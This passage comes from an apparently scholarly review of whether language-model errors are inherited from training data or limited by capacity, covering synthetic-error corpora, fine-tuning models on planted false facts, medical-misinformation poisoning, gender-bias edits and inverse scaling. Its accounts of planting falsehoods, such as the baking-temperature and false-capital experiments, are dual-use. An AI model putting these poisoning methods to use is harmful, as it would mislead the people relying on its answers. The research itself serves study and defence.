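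The first version of the paper reported such a trend. In its corpora, the false rule for each problem was picked at random from a set, and the smallest model's pairwise accuracy rose from 46.6% with one rule in the set to 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. Measured as shares, the results are 47.9%, 47.8% and 38.7%. The apparent trend arose because the false solutions split their probability. In another set of corpora, the length of the false rule system varied in four stages, and the 86M model's share fell from 55.6% at the shortest to 51.3% at the longest. The current version withdraws the claim of a gradual effect and keeps compression only as one interpretation of the contrast between random and coherent errors.

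The 55.6% is anomalous because it comes from a corpus with a single false rule, where the share should have been about 50%, as it was in every other single-rule corpus. The share was even higher for smaller models, at 57.5% to 63.0%. A possible explanation is that this false rule was harder to learn than the true one. A model that can't apply the false rule will favour the correct solution by default. This effect would fade as models grow, and the share did fall with model size.

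Random errors differ from coherent ones in two ways: they take many forms, and the form can't be predicted from the problem. Krestnikov separated these two properties by using errors that took up to ten forms but followed a learnable cue. The false answer to a × b was the true product plus one of ten numbers in a fixed table, and a digit calculated from the problem determined which number was added. In the 474M model, the correct answer's share was 43.4% against these errors and 54.9% against random ones.

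The models partly learned the cue. When the correct answer competes only with the false answer that the cue selects, its share should be 50% if a model has learned the cue fully and about 91% if it hasn't learned it at all. The 474M model scored 65%. When the cue depended on two or three digits, it scored 89% and 92%, so it had learned little or nothing of the cue. With these cues, the correct answer's share against all the false answers returned to about 50%. This suggests that models resist errors they can't predict, and that predictability matters more than the number of forms the errors take.

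The evidence is not conclusive. The 43.4% figure is below the baseline, so it has the usual ambiguity, and the two corpora came from the same generator but contained different problems. The correct answer also remained more likely than the false answer the cue selected. Krestnikov therefore reports a difference in shares and doesn't claim that the model preferred the false answers. The result was replicated in models of 1.12, 2.16 and 3.08 billion parameters, though each trained on less than half of the available text.

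### Speakers with false beliefs

In ordinary text, who wrote a statement is a good clue to whether it is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) built this clue into an arithmetic corpus in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Each line names a speaker and gives an equation with an invented operator, which has one true meaning and one false one. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, 3 op 2 is 5 when the speaker is right and 1 when the speaker is wrong. Truthful speakers use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful speakers use it at most 20% of the time.

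In one experiment, researchers trained a small four-layer model from scratch on equations by seven speakers, A to G. Speakers A, B and C used all four operators. The other four never used the fourth operator, so the model had no direct evidence of what they believed about it. In one version of the corpus, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. The model then gave mostly true answers on the fourth operator for G, who had been truthful about the other three, and mostly false answers for D, who had been untruthful about them.

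In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model now tended to give false answers for G, because the speaker most similar to G was wrong about the fourth operator. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model can extend truthfulness to a new topic only if the truthful speakers in its data have something in common.

D's false answers on the fourth operator are inherited errors because the model learned a pattern from the training text that produces them, even though D never gave those answers there. They are unlikely to be capacity-limited, because the same model answers the same sum correctly when the line names a different speaker.

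Joshi and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, on the model's state just before it answered. The probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whether or not the speaker was truthful. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation, used as a control, less than 48% and about 25% of the time. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the speaker.

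The design has no clean-data control, so it can't show how many mistakes the model would have made if trained only on true equations. The problem is also easier than in real text because the speaker's name is always given and the true and false answers are equally hard to compute. Joshi and colleagues note that this equal difficulty leaves open whether the truth has an advantage when it is simpler than the alternatives. Krestnikov's corpora address a similar question.

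### From synthetic problems to real text

Calculating the correct answer's share of the probability requires a list of every false answer, which is easy to make for a mathematical product but hard for a sentence. Krestnikov tried the method on Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names with other names of the same type. With random replacements, each paragraph had an average of 2,764 possible false versions. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have given the correct version a share close to 100%, but the share was between 1.7% and 5.6% because the tiny probabilities of thousands of false versions added up to far more than the probability of the correct one. The measure therefore didn't work for random replacements, and whether models resist random errors in ordinary prose remains unknown. With consistent replacements, the average share was 52.4%, close to the baseline, but only 25 problems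 had versions of matched length.

Some researchers have planted falsehoods in much larger corpora. *Gaperon* (2025) describes open French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The training text included 130 entries about invented facts and entities, but the paper does not study how misinformation spreads, leaving that for future work.

A very small amount of false text may be enough to make a model give more harmful answers. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when Alber and colleagues made 0.001% of a training set medical misinformation, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a general benchmark can miss an inherited error, and the test has to include questions about the planted subject. The comparison model in such an experiment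 isn't trained on the planted falsehoods, but it is still trained on the errors that were already in the text.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Planted errors can also differ from the errors that models make on their own. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compares the two in models trained to add long numbers. The models still performed well when random answers replaced up to 80% of the answers in part of their training data. A model's own answers did more harm than random replacements at similar accuracy. A model's own mistakes are biased in particular directions, which probably makes them behave more like coherent errors.

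Havrilla and Iyer, cited in *Shape of Thought* (2025), found that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in their training data but are very sensitive to logical errors that spoil all the later steps. An experiment that plants only isolated miscalculations may therefore underestimate the damage that real errors do.

Planted errors can even improve a model if a correction follows each one. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on generated school-level word problems. The solutions define one quantity at a time, and each planted error is the start of a definition for a quantity that can't yet be calculated. A marker then cancels the false start, and the solution continues correctly. The comparison model trained on the same number of tokens with no errors, so its training data included more problems.

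On problems longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training data to 94% when each step in the data had a 50% chance of a false start. The models also made errors less often than their training data did. With a 20% chance of an error at each step, a model that matched the data perfectly and sampled its answers would make about one false start every four steps, but the trained models averaged fewer than 0.3 per problem. Ye and colleagues point out that a correct step is still the more likely choice at each point, so a low temperature suppresses the errors.

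The results were different when the model had already been trained on error-free solutions. Fine-tuning only a small number of its parameters on the same corrected errors did not significantly improve it. Full retraining did, but it took as much computation as training on the corrected errors from the start.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, looked more closely at why fine-tuning on corrected errors can fail. They fine-tuned three existing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One copy of each model trained only on correct solutions. The other trained on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors, each followed by a statement that a mistake had occurred and then the correct step. The training loss excluded the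 wrong steps, so the models were not directly trained to produce them.

Accuracy on multiplication improved by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, two models improved by roughly 10 points and the third did not improve. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the models continue. Some of the errors were injected, and others were natural mistakes made by the copy trained on correct solutions.

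| Model and task | Injected errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Unrealistic injected errors probably don't explain the result. Wu and colleagues designed the errors after inspecting real mistakes, then checked that the two matched. They took 100 faulty multiplications from each model and, for each one, drew 10,000 injected errors for the step where it went wrong. In at least 95% of cases, these included the model's exact mistake.

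Injected and natural errors differed in where they occurred. The procedure injected errors at random steps, so many probably fell on steps the model could do easily, where its own calculation would contradict what was written. A natural error depends on its context and occurs at a step where the model's calculation goes wrong, so repeating the calculation is likely to give the same wrong result. Qwen2.5 detected 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake.

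Checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. To test whether this explained the failure, Wu and colleagues included Sudoku, where checking a move only requires looking for a clash. The models still missed most natural errors. So a planted error can match a capacity-limited error digit for digit and still be much easier for a model to detect and correct.

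## Swapping or adding data in models already trained

Training a model from scratch both with and without planted errors takes twice the compute of a single run. Even BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, takes more than 500 GPU-hours per run, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026). To save compute, researchers who want to study larger models usually start from one that somebody else has pretrained, then change the fine-tuning data, add documents late in training, or rerun a short stretch of pretraining on edited text.

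### Exchanging instruction data between two models

Itzhak and colleagues call their two-by-two exchange *cross-tuning*. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B because both have public training data and public instruction data (the example requests and responses used in fine-tuning). OLMo's instruction dataset is Tulu-2 and T5's is Flan. They fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, using three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. The seeds change the order of the examples and the starting values of newly added parameters.

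They scored each model on 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to matched prompts. In the test for anchoring, the control prompt asks a manager what percentage of some equipment to allocate to a project. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For most of the biases the score is, in simplified form,

score = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a human-like bias. A model that allocates 40% without the anchor and 60% with it scores −1 × (40 − 60)/60 = 0.33. Each of these biases has 1,000 test cases, and Itzhak and colleagues treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

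Changing only the seed could reverse the direction of a bias. With three different seeds, OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averages over the three seeds were steadier but correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and grouped the points by pretrained model or by instruction data to find out which factor mattered more. The *silhouette score* compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap.

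| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by pretrained model gives the highest score in every column, but 0.104 is still low. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, and the equivalent difference for instruction data was 4%.

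The last column comes from six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These models are a useful check because they had full fine-tuning under ordinary conditions, but the test is statistically weak. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by pretrained model would rank first by chance one time in ten.

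The main experiment probably understates the effect of instruction data because it used a reduced version of the developers' fine-tuning. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their T5 models fine-tuned on Flan averaged 0.10 for one form of belief bias and 0.19 for status-quo bias, while the developers' own Flan-T5 scored 0.50 and 0.86.

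### An earlier result that seems to disagree

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Instructed to Bias* that instruction tuning introduces biases or strengthens them. They used a few classic tests to compare models before and after fine-tuning. One tests for the certainty effect, where people take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Another tests for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

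| Bias score, before and after fine-tuning | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

The two findings are compatible because the experiments measure different things. The 2023 comparison measures how far fine-tuning moves a model's scores. Cross-tuning tests what makes patterns of bias differ among models that have all been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on almost any instructions could bring out a bias that pretraining had already determined, which is how Itzhak and colleagues interpret their later result.

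A score near zero before fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because a model that chooses between the two gambles at random scores zero, and so does a model that reasons perfectly. The pretrained models in *Instructed to Bias* often continued with more questions instead of answering, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Some of the increase after fine-tuning may therefore come from models learning to respond to the question, much as the smallest models tested by Hagendorff and colleagues were too weak to give the tempting answer. Fine-tuning can also move a model away from the human pattern, as it did when OLMo's certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13.

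### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

Even if pretraining determines most of the pattern, the pretraining text is only one possible cause, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. Llama 2 and Mistral have about the same number of parameters, so size can't explain their differences, but design and training length still could. If some biases follow from architecture, as Wu, Guo and Yiu argue for anchoring, models would group by pretrained model even if they had all been trained on the same text.

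A decisive experiment would pretrain two models with the same architecture, parameter count, tokeniser, training schedule and document order. In one model's corpus, experimenters would replace the passages that carry the error with correct passages of the same length on the same subject. The corpora would otherwise be identical, and both models would then get the same fine-tuning. The experiment would need several seeds per corpus, given how much seeds alone can change a bias score, and at least two model sizes, because the effect of the data can depend on capacity.

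### Adding false facts to a finished model

Fine-tuning an existing model on false text keeps its architecture and size fixed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant with 70 billion parameters. To teach it the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they began with a detailed description of a world in which this is true. They had a language model turn the description into 40,000 varied documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the assistant on the combined set.

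The model was fine-tuned on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, and it typically began to give the false answer between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more documents. The 24 false facts ranged from invented recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The probability the model gave to the false answer before any fine-tuning predicted success well, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests.

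A model might repeat a planted sentence but use the fact nowhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks in which the fact matters only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against it for four turns. Most of the plausible falsehoods survived these challenges, and having the model reason longer before answering made little difference. Blatant falsehoods held up less well. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text containing it.

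This is good evidence that data alone can produce an error. The original model gave the ordinary baking temperature, and fine-tuning didn't change its architecture or remove any parameters, so capacity can't explain the change. But the experiment doesn't show where any naturally occurring error came from, since a model can also produce a wrong answer that nobody planted.

The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the synthetic documents hardly mattered, whereas in the arithmetic corpora of Joshi and colleagues, the model's answer depended on the named speaker. The difference may be that the synthetic documents all agreed with each other, so knowing the source didn't help the model predict which answer would follow.

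#### A control for the extra training

Any further training can change a model, even if all the new text is true. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, controlled for this by training one copy of each model on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another on matching true ones, such as the same sentence with Paris. For Qwen3.5-9B, the copy trained on false statements scored 4.39 points below the original model on a broad knowledge test, but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on true statements. Comparing it only with the original model would have made the whole loss look like damage from misinformation.

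They also tested whether the false capitals affected decisions. In a guessing game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight city cards. The table gives the share of wrong picks for two sizes of Qwen2.5, covering all four cells of a two-by-two design.

| | True statements | False statements | Cost of false statements |
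|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 43.5% | 65.6% | 22.1 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 8.6% | 12.4% | 3.8 points |
| Gain from capacity | 34.9 points | 53.2 points | |

Here the false data harmed the small model more than the larger one, the reverse of the invented example in the opening section. The two models barely differed on direct questions, where the small one preferred the false capital 100% of the time and the larger one 97.2%. The larger model presumably still had the true capital from pretraining and used it when a question differed from the planted sentences. Whether capacity worsens an inherited error or protects against it may therefore depend on the wording of the test questions.

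The small model picked the planted false capital 14.4 points more often than its control did, and it picked cards that were neither the true capital nor the planted one 7.7 points more often. When some of the model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the fixed rule can select a third city. Counting only the mistakes that match the planted text would therefore miss about a third of the extra mistakes.

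### Why late additions may act differently

An error in pretraining text is usually rare, and correct statements elsewhere in the text contradict it. Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 20 million tokens of documents about one false fact would make up less than one part in 700,000 of that text, and many other pages would give the correct answer. In the fine-tuning data used by Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents supported the false fact. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a design that restores some of the correct statements by training existing models on mixtures in which 10% to 100% of the statements about each fact are false.

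Experiments can also vary when the data is added. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents before instruction tuning and another copy on the same kind of documents afterwards. The documents described an AI model with a strong concern for animal welfare and mentioned invented companies and people. Both copies came to treat the invented names as real, with probabilities of 94% to 95%.

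The two copies differed in almost everything else. The copy trained on the documents late assigned a 61% probability of being real to invented names that appeared in none of the documents. The early copy's figure was only 5 points higher than that of a control that never saw the documents. The late copy got 3% of school mathematics problems right, while the early copy got 92%. The late copy also showed the animal-welfare behaviour more strongly, scoring 66, compared with 46 for the early copy and 29 for the control. In a separate test of late training, the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

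Training a model on new documents can itself cause errors that are neither inherited nor capacity-limited, which is a problem for this whole method. The failed mathematics problems are an example, because the documents contained no false arithmetic to copy and the model could do the sums before this training. The early copy then received only 200,000 instruction examples, far fewer than a commercial assistant receives, so the contrast could be smaller or larger in practice.

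Narrow training text seems to be part of the problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a bias that such text leaves in a network's internal activity. Mixing in two parts of general pretraining text for each part of narrow text roughly halved the bias's effect on the model's predictions.

Late corrections aren't equivalent to clean pretraining either, since a model can evidently give corrected answers and still show lasting effects of the earlier data. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the affected countries, the model gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. In one set of runs, training on the true capitals restored direct answers to between 96.4% and 100% correct, but those models then picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that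 had never seen the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction. In another set of runs, where the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, most of the ability to pick the right card came back.

### Removing or rewriting pretraining text

Changing the pretraining text itself avoids these problems. The closest match to the decisive comparison at a useful scale is a set of 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of text, with all other settings the same. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social stereotypes in these models by comparing, for example, the probability of a sentence calling Italians lazy with that of the same sentence calling them diligent. A score of 50% means a model favours neither kind of sentence overall.

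The pattern of stereotypes was much the same whatever the mixture. Across five blends of two corpora, the overall score on one test ranged from 60.97% to 63.49%, with no steady trend. That spread of 2.5 points is about what differences in random seed would produce. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their seed, the standard deviation on the same test was 0.84 points, and five runs with that much variation would typically span about 2 points. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

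The training text may still matter, because all 25 mixtures consist largely of ordinary human writing and none was built to exclude stereotypes. If every source contains a stereotype, removing one source leaves many examples of it in the others. Yahia and colleagues also found that models favoured the stereotyped sentence more often when its words occurred together more often in the training text. This link was absent at the start of training but appeared within 2,000 steps. It suggests that the models inherited the stereotypes from the data, though a correlation can't prove this.

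Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, provide stronger causal evidence because they edited specific documents. They took saved intermediate versions of OLMo 2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and reran a short stretch of pretraining with the same documents in the same order, apart from their edits. They targeted a real error in which a model with a gender bias links a pronoun to the wrong profession, as it may with "she" in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned the affected professions. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for male-dominated and female-dominated professions.

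The edited and unedited runs used the same number of parameters and the same amount of training, so at least part of the error came from the data. Each run was repeated three times because even identical reruns gave slightly different models. The training stretches were short, at 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, and came early in pretraining, so the effect on a finished model could be different.

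Their experiments with true facts show how hard it is to find all the relevant text. They selected science questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had just learned to answer, then replaced the documents that a keyword search matched to those questions. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 50.6%, still twice the 25% baseline for always giving the most common answer. For simpler facts, such as capitals, removing every document that mentioned both the country and its capital also left accuracy well above the baseline. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either one, up to 43.7% of the text. An error that remains after a clean-up could therefore still be inherited from documents the search missed.

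Removal is easier to test when experimenters know exactly which examples are false. *DATE-LM* (2025) uses training examples with planted errors, such as text that attributes an Italian cheese to Canada. After the ten most influential examples for each subject were removed, retrained models gave the planted wrong answers less often. Methods that traced influence through the model worked better than simpler ways of choosing what to remove.

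Trhlik and colleagues retrained a small BERT-like model from scratch, which takes about 30 hours of processor time. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, making the corpus about 59% larger. Bias fell clearly, but it fell only slightly when they instead duplicated the same number of random sentences, so repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement.

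What replaces removed text can matter as much as the removal. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), filtering out text about AI brought only marginal gains for models whose training already included extra documents about well-behaved AI. Removing text without replacing it can also make errors harder to classify. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining to remove medical ability. The filter worked better on larger models, and for the largest it had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Someone who saw only that model's medical mistakes could easily attribute them to a lack of capacity. Deleting a false statement without supplying the true one risks the same confusion, because it can turn an inherited error into a gap in the model's knowledge.

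## Changing model size and training length on the same data

Editing the training text tests whether an error comes from the data. The opposite design keeps the text fixed and changes the model's capacity. Capacity-limited errors should shrink as models get bigger or train for longer, while inherited errors should persist or grow. This design is popular because anyone can download a family of models in several sizes and plot their scores, without editing a corpus.

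### Why the text and its order have to match

Comparing models of different sizes isolates the effect of capacity only if they were all trained on the same text, and developers often train their models on very different amounts. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so published compute figures can be used to estimate how many tokens a model was trained on. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists nearly the same training compute for two DeepMind models, 546 × 10²¹ operations for Gopher and 563 × 10²¹ for Chinchilla. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion, so Gopher must have been trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens and Chinchilla on about 1.3 trillion. If the two make different mistakes, the extra trillion tokens may be the reason.

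Training length can also vary with model size within a family. Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens. The largest has 540 billion parameters, and its compute figure implies about 780 billion training tokens. Fine-tuning can vary with size too. For example, the Qwen team trained its smaller Qwen3 assistants partly on the outputs of larger ones.

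The order of the training data matters because researchers often compare models partway through training. If two models get the same corpus in different orders, one may have trained on thousands of examples of a misconception by the halfway point and the other on very few. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, is a family of eight models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same dataset, the Pile, in the same order. EleutherAI saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 2 billion tokens. At any given checkpoint, all eight models have trained on exactly the same text.

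Comparing early and late checkpoints of one Pythia model is a weaker test, because the late checkpoint has been trained with more compute and on more text. If it repeats a misconception more often, it may have fitted the earlier text better, or the misconception may have appeared only in the later text. Comparing models of different sizes at the same checkpoint avoids this problem, but parameters and compute still increase together, as they did in Krestnikov's experiments.

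### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*TruthfulQA* was the first well-known case of inverse scaling. Lin and colleagues tested several model families and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. They also changed a few words in the questions so that no misconception applied, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. The style of the questions therefore probably didn't cause the larger models' errors.

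TruthfulQA's question selection is a weakness. The paper tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded most of those the model answered correctly, which left 437, then added another 380 written without this filter. Filtering would make the largest GPT-3 model look worse than the smaller GPT-3 models even if size had no effect. It is a weaker explanation for the results from the other model families, which were not used in the filtering.

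In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find more cases. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, after testing them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned five orders of magnitude in training compute. They also had crowd workers check a sample of the answers, because a true-or-false quiz with swapped labels would almost certainly show inverse scaling. For every winning task, the workers agreed with at least 98% of the sampled labels.

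McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the 11 results:

- *Strong prior*: the model repeats a memorised sequence instead of following the prompt. Asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", it writes "fonder".
- *Unwanted imitation*: the model copies an undesirable pattern in its training data.
- *Distractor task*: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one, such as rounding to a number of decimal places when the question asks for significant figures.
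- *Misleading examples*: the worked examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule.

They attribute only one of the 11 winning tasks to imitation. That task, Modus Tollens, gives the model "if P, then Q" and "not Q" and tests whether it accepts "not P" as a valid conclusion. Even for this task, it is uncertain whether the error comes from humans. The crowd workers, who could use the internet, agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time, so if the models are copying a human fallacy, these workers mostly avoided it.

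Errors with the first cause count as inherited because the model learns the answer "fonder" from its training text, even though that text contains nothing false to correct.

#### The same tasks on Pythia

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, ran the fixed-data version of this comparison. They tested all eight Pythia models on the contest's ten winning multiple-choice tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, at eight checkpoints from 4 billion to 300 billion training tokens. For each task, they fitted a linear regression of accuracy on the logarithm of model size, the logarithm of training tokens, and their interaction. A negative interaction means that further training harms larger models more.

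All three effects were negative and statistically significant on five of the twelve tasks. The clearest case was the version of TruthfulQA that compares the total probability of the true answers with that of the false ones. Since all the models had been trained on the same text at each checkpoint, differences in data can't explain why the larger ones did worse.

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the 11 winning tasks. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, a pattern they call *U-shaped scaling*, and rose throughout on the last. The table compares the results.

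| Task | Proposed cause | Pythia, up to 12 billion | PaLM, up to 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, both versions | Unwanted imitation | Falls | Not among the tasks |
| Modus Tollens | Unwanted imitation | No clear pattern | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Strong prior | Falls | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Strong prior | Falls in the two largest | Falls |
| Resisting Correction | Strong prior | Falls in the largest | U-shaped |
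| Prompt Injection | Strong prior | Not among the tasks | Falls |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor task | Falls | Falls |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor task | No clear pattern | Falls |
| NeQA | Distractor task | No clear pattern | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Distractor task | No clear pattern | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | Falls | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | Falls in the largest | Rises |

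The Pythia models clearly got worse on at least one task for every proposed cause, although Modus Tollens, the contest's one case of imitation, shows no clear pattern. Michaelov and Bergen note that the four causes don't predict which tasks will show inverse scaling, in their results or the contest's. If imitation were the usual reason performance falls, the causes should predict which tasks show inverse scaling.

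### What a falling curve leaves open

Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation for the U shape, which they call speculative. A small model can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so it scores about as well as chance. A medium-sized model can do the distractor, which lowers its score below chance, and a large model can tell the two tasks apart. If so, the falling part of the curve is due to a capacity limit, and a study that stopped at medium-sized models could easily mistake it for an inherited error.

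The model size at which performance starts to fall also varies. Pythia models show no clear pattern up to 12 billion parameters on either Sig Figs or NeQA, which adds "not" to ordinary questions. According to Michaelov and Bergen, the contest's results for Anthropic's models show performance on both tasks starting to fall at 13 and 52 billion. In PaLM, performance has recovered by 540 billion. The three model families were trained on different text, so their results don't form one continuous curve, but they show why extrapolating from any one of them is risky.

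The recovery is often partial. On several of the U-shaped tasks, including Modus Tollens, PaLM's largest model scored about the same as its smallest or worse. Each curve also rests on only four models, and the smallest was trained on a small fraction of the text, so the evidence for any shape is weak.

The prompt can also change the shape of the scaling curve. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, the curves for the four tasks on which accuracy had kept falling with model size became U-shaped or flat. On Modus Tollens, an example with its reasoning written out brought models of every size to nearly perfect accuracy, so the smaller models' earlier errors can't have come from a lack of parameters. They may still have been inherited from the data, because a model can learn both a fallacy and the valid inference from its training text, and an example may make the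 valid one more likely.

A rising curve also doesn't prove that the data were sound. Among models trained on Krestnikov's corpora with random errors, larger models gave the correct answer a larger share of the probability, even though half of the solutions in the training data were false.

Comparing two kinds of question on the same models gives better evidence than one curve. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) describes how the gap between two kinds of test material changes as training compute rises and the dataset stays the same:

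G(F) = γ F^Δβ,

where F is training compute, G is the error on one kind of material divided by the error on the other, γ is the initial ratio, and Δβ is the difference between their rates of improvement. The gap widens if Δβ is positive and closes if it is negative. Suppose that questions about misconceptions start with 1.2 times the error of matched questions, that F counts multiples of the smallest model's compute, and that Δβ is 0.05. With 100 times the compute, the ratio is 1.2 × 100^0.05, or about 1.5. A widening gap like this is harder to blame on a general failure to understand questions, which would affect both kinds. It could still arise if the matched questions were easier, so a second family of models trained on corrected text would be better still.

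The curves above describe models from 2023 and earlier. GPT-4, the most recent of them, still fixed a spelling mistake that the Resisting Correction task required it to copy. Testing the assistants of 2025 and 2026 on the same questions wouldn't extend the curves. Michaelov and Bergen compared the probabilities that pretrained models gave to fixed answers, whereas current assistants have been extensively fine-tuned and often reason in writing before they reply. The questions have also been public for years, so newer training text may include them and their answers. A perfect score from a current assistant would therefore be little evidence about whether pretraining on human text still pushes larger models towards misconceptions. Testing that would require new questions and a newer model family built like Pythia.

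### Dividing error into bias and variance

Accuracy records how often a model is wrong but not whether it is wrong in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with a standard formula:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers 12, 14, 12 and 14 on four attempts. Its average answer is 13, which is 3 too high, so bias² is 9. Each attempt is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is (4 + 16 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10, which equals bias² plus variance. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the average squared error, which here is 10%. For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the average squared errors.

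The same formula applies to a multiple-choice answer written as a list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If a model picks the right option on 40% of attempts and one particular wrong option on 60%, its average answer is (0.4, 0.6) and the correct answer is (1, 0). Bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the variance is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version that replaces squared distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, but find similar patterns with both.

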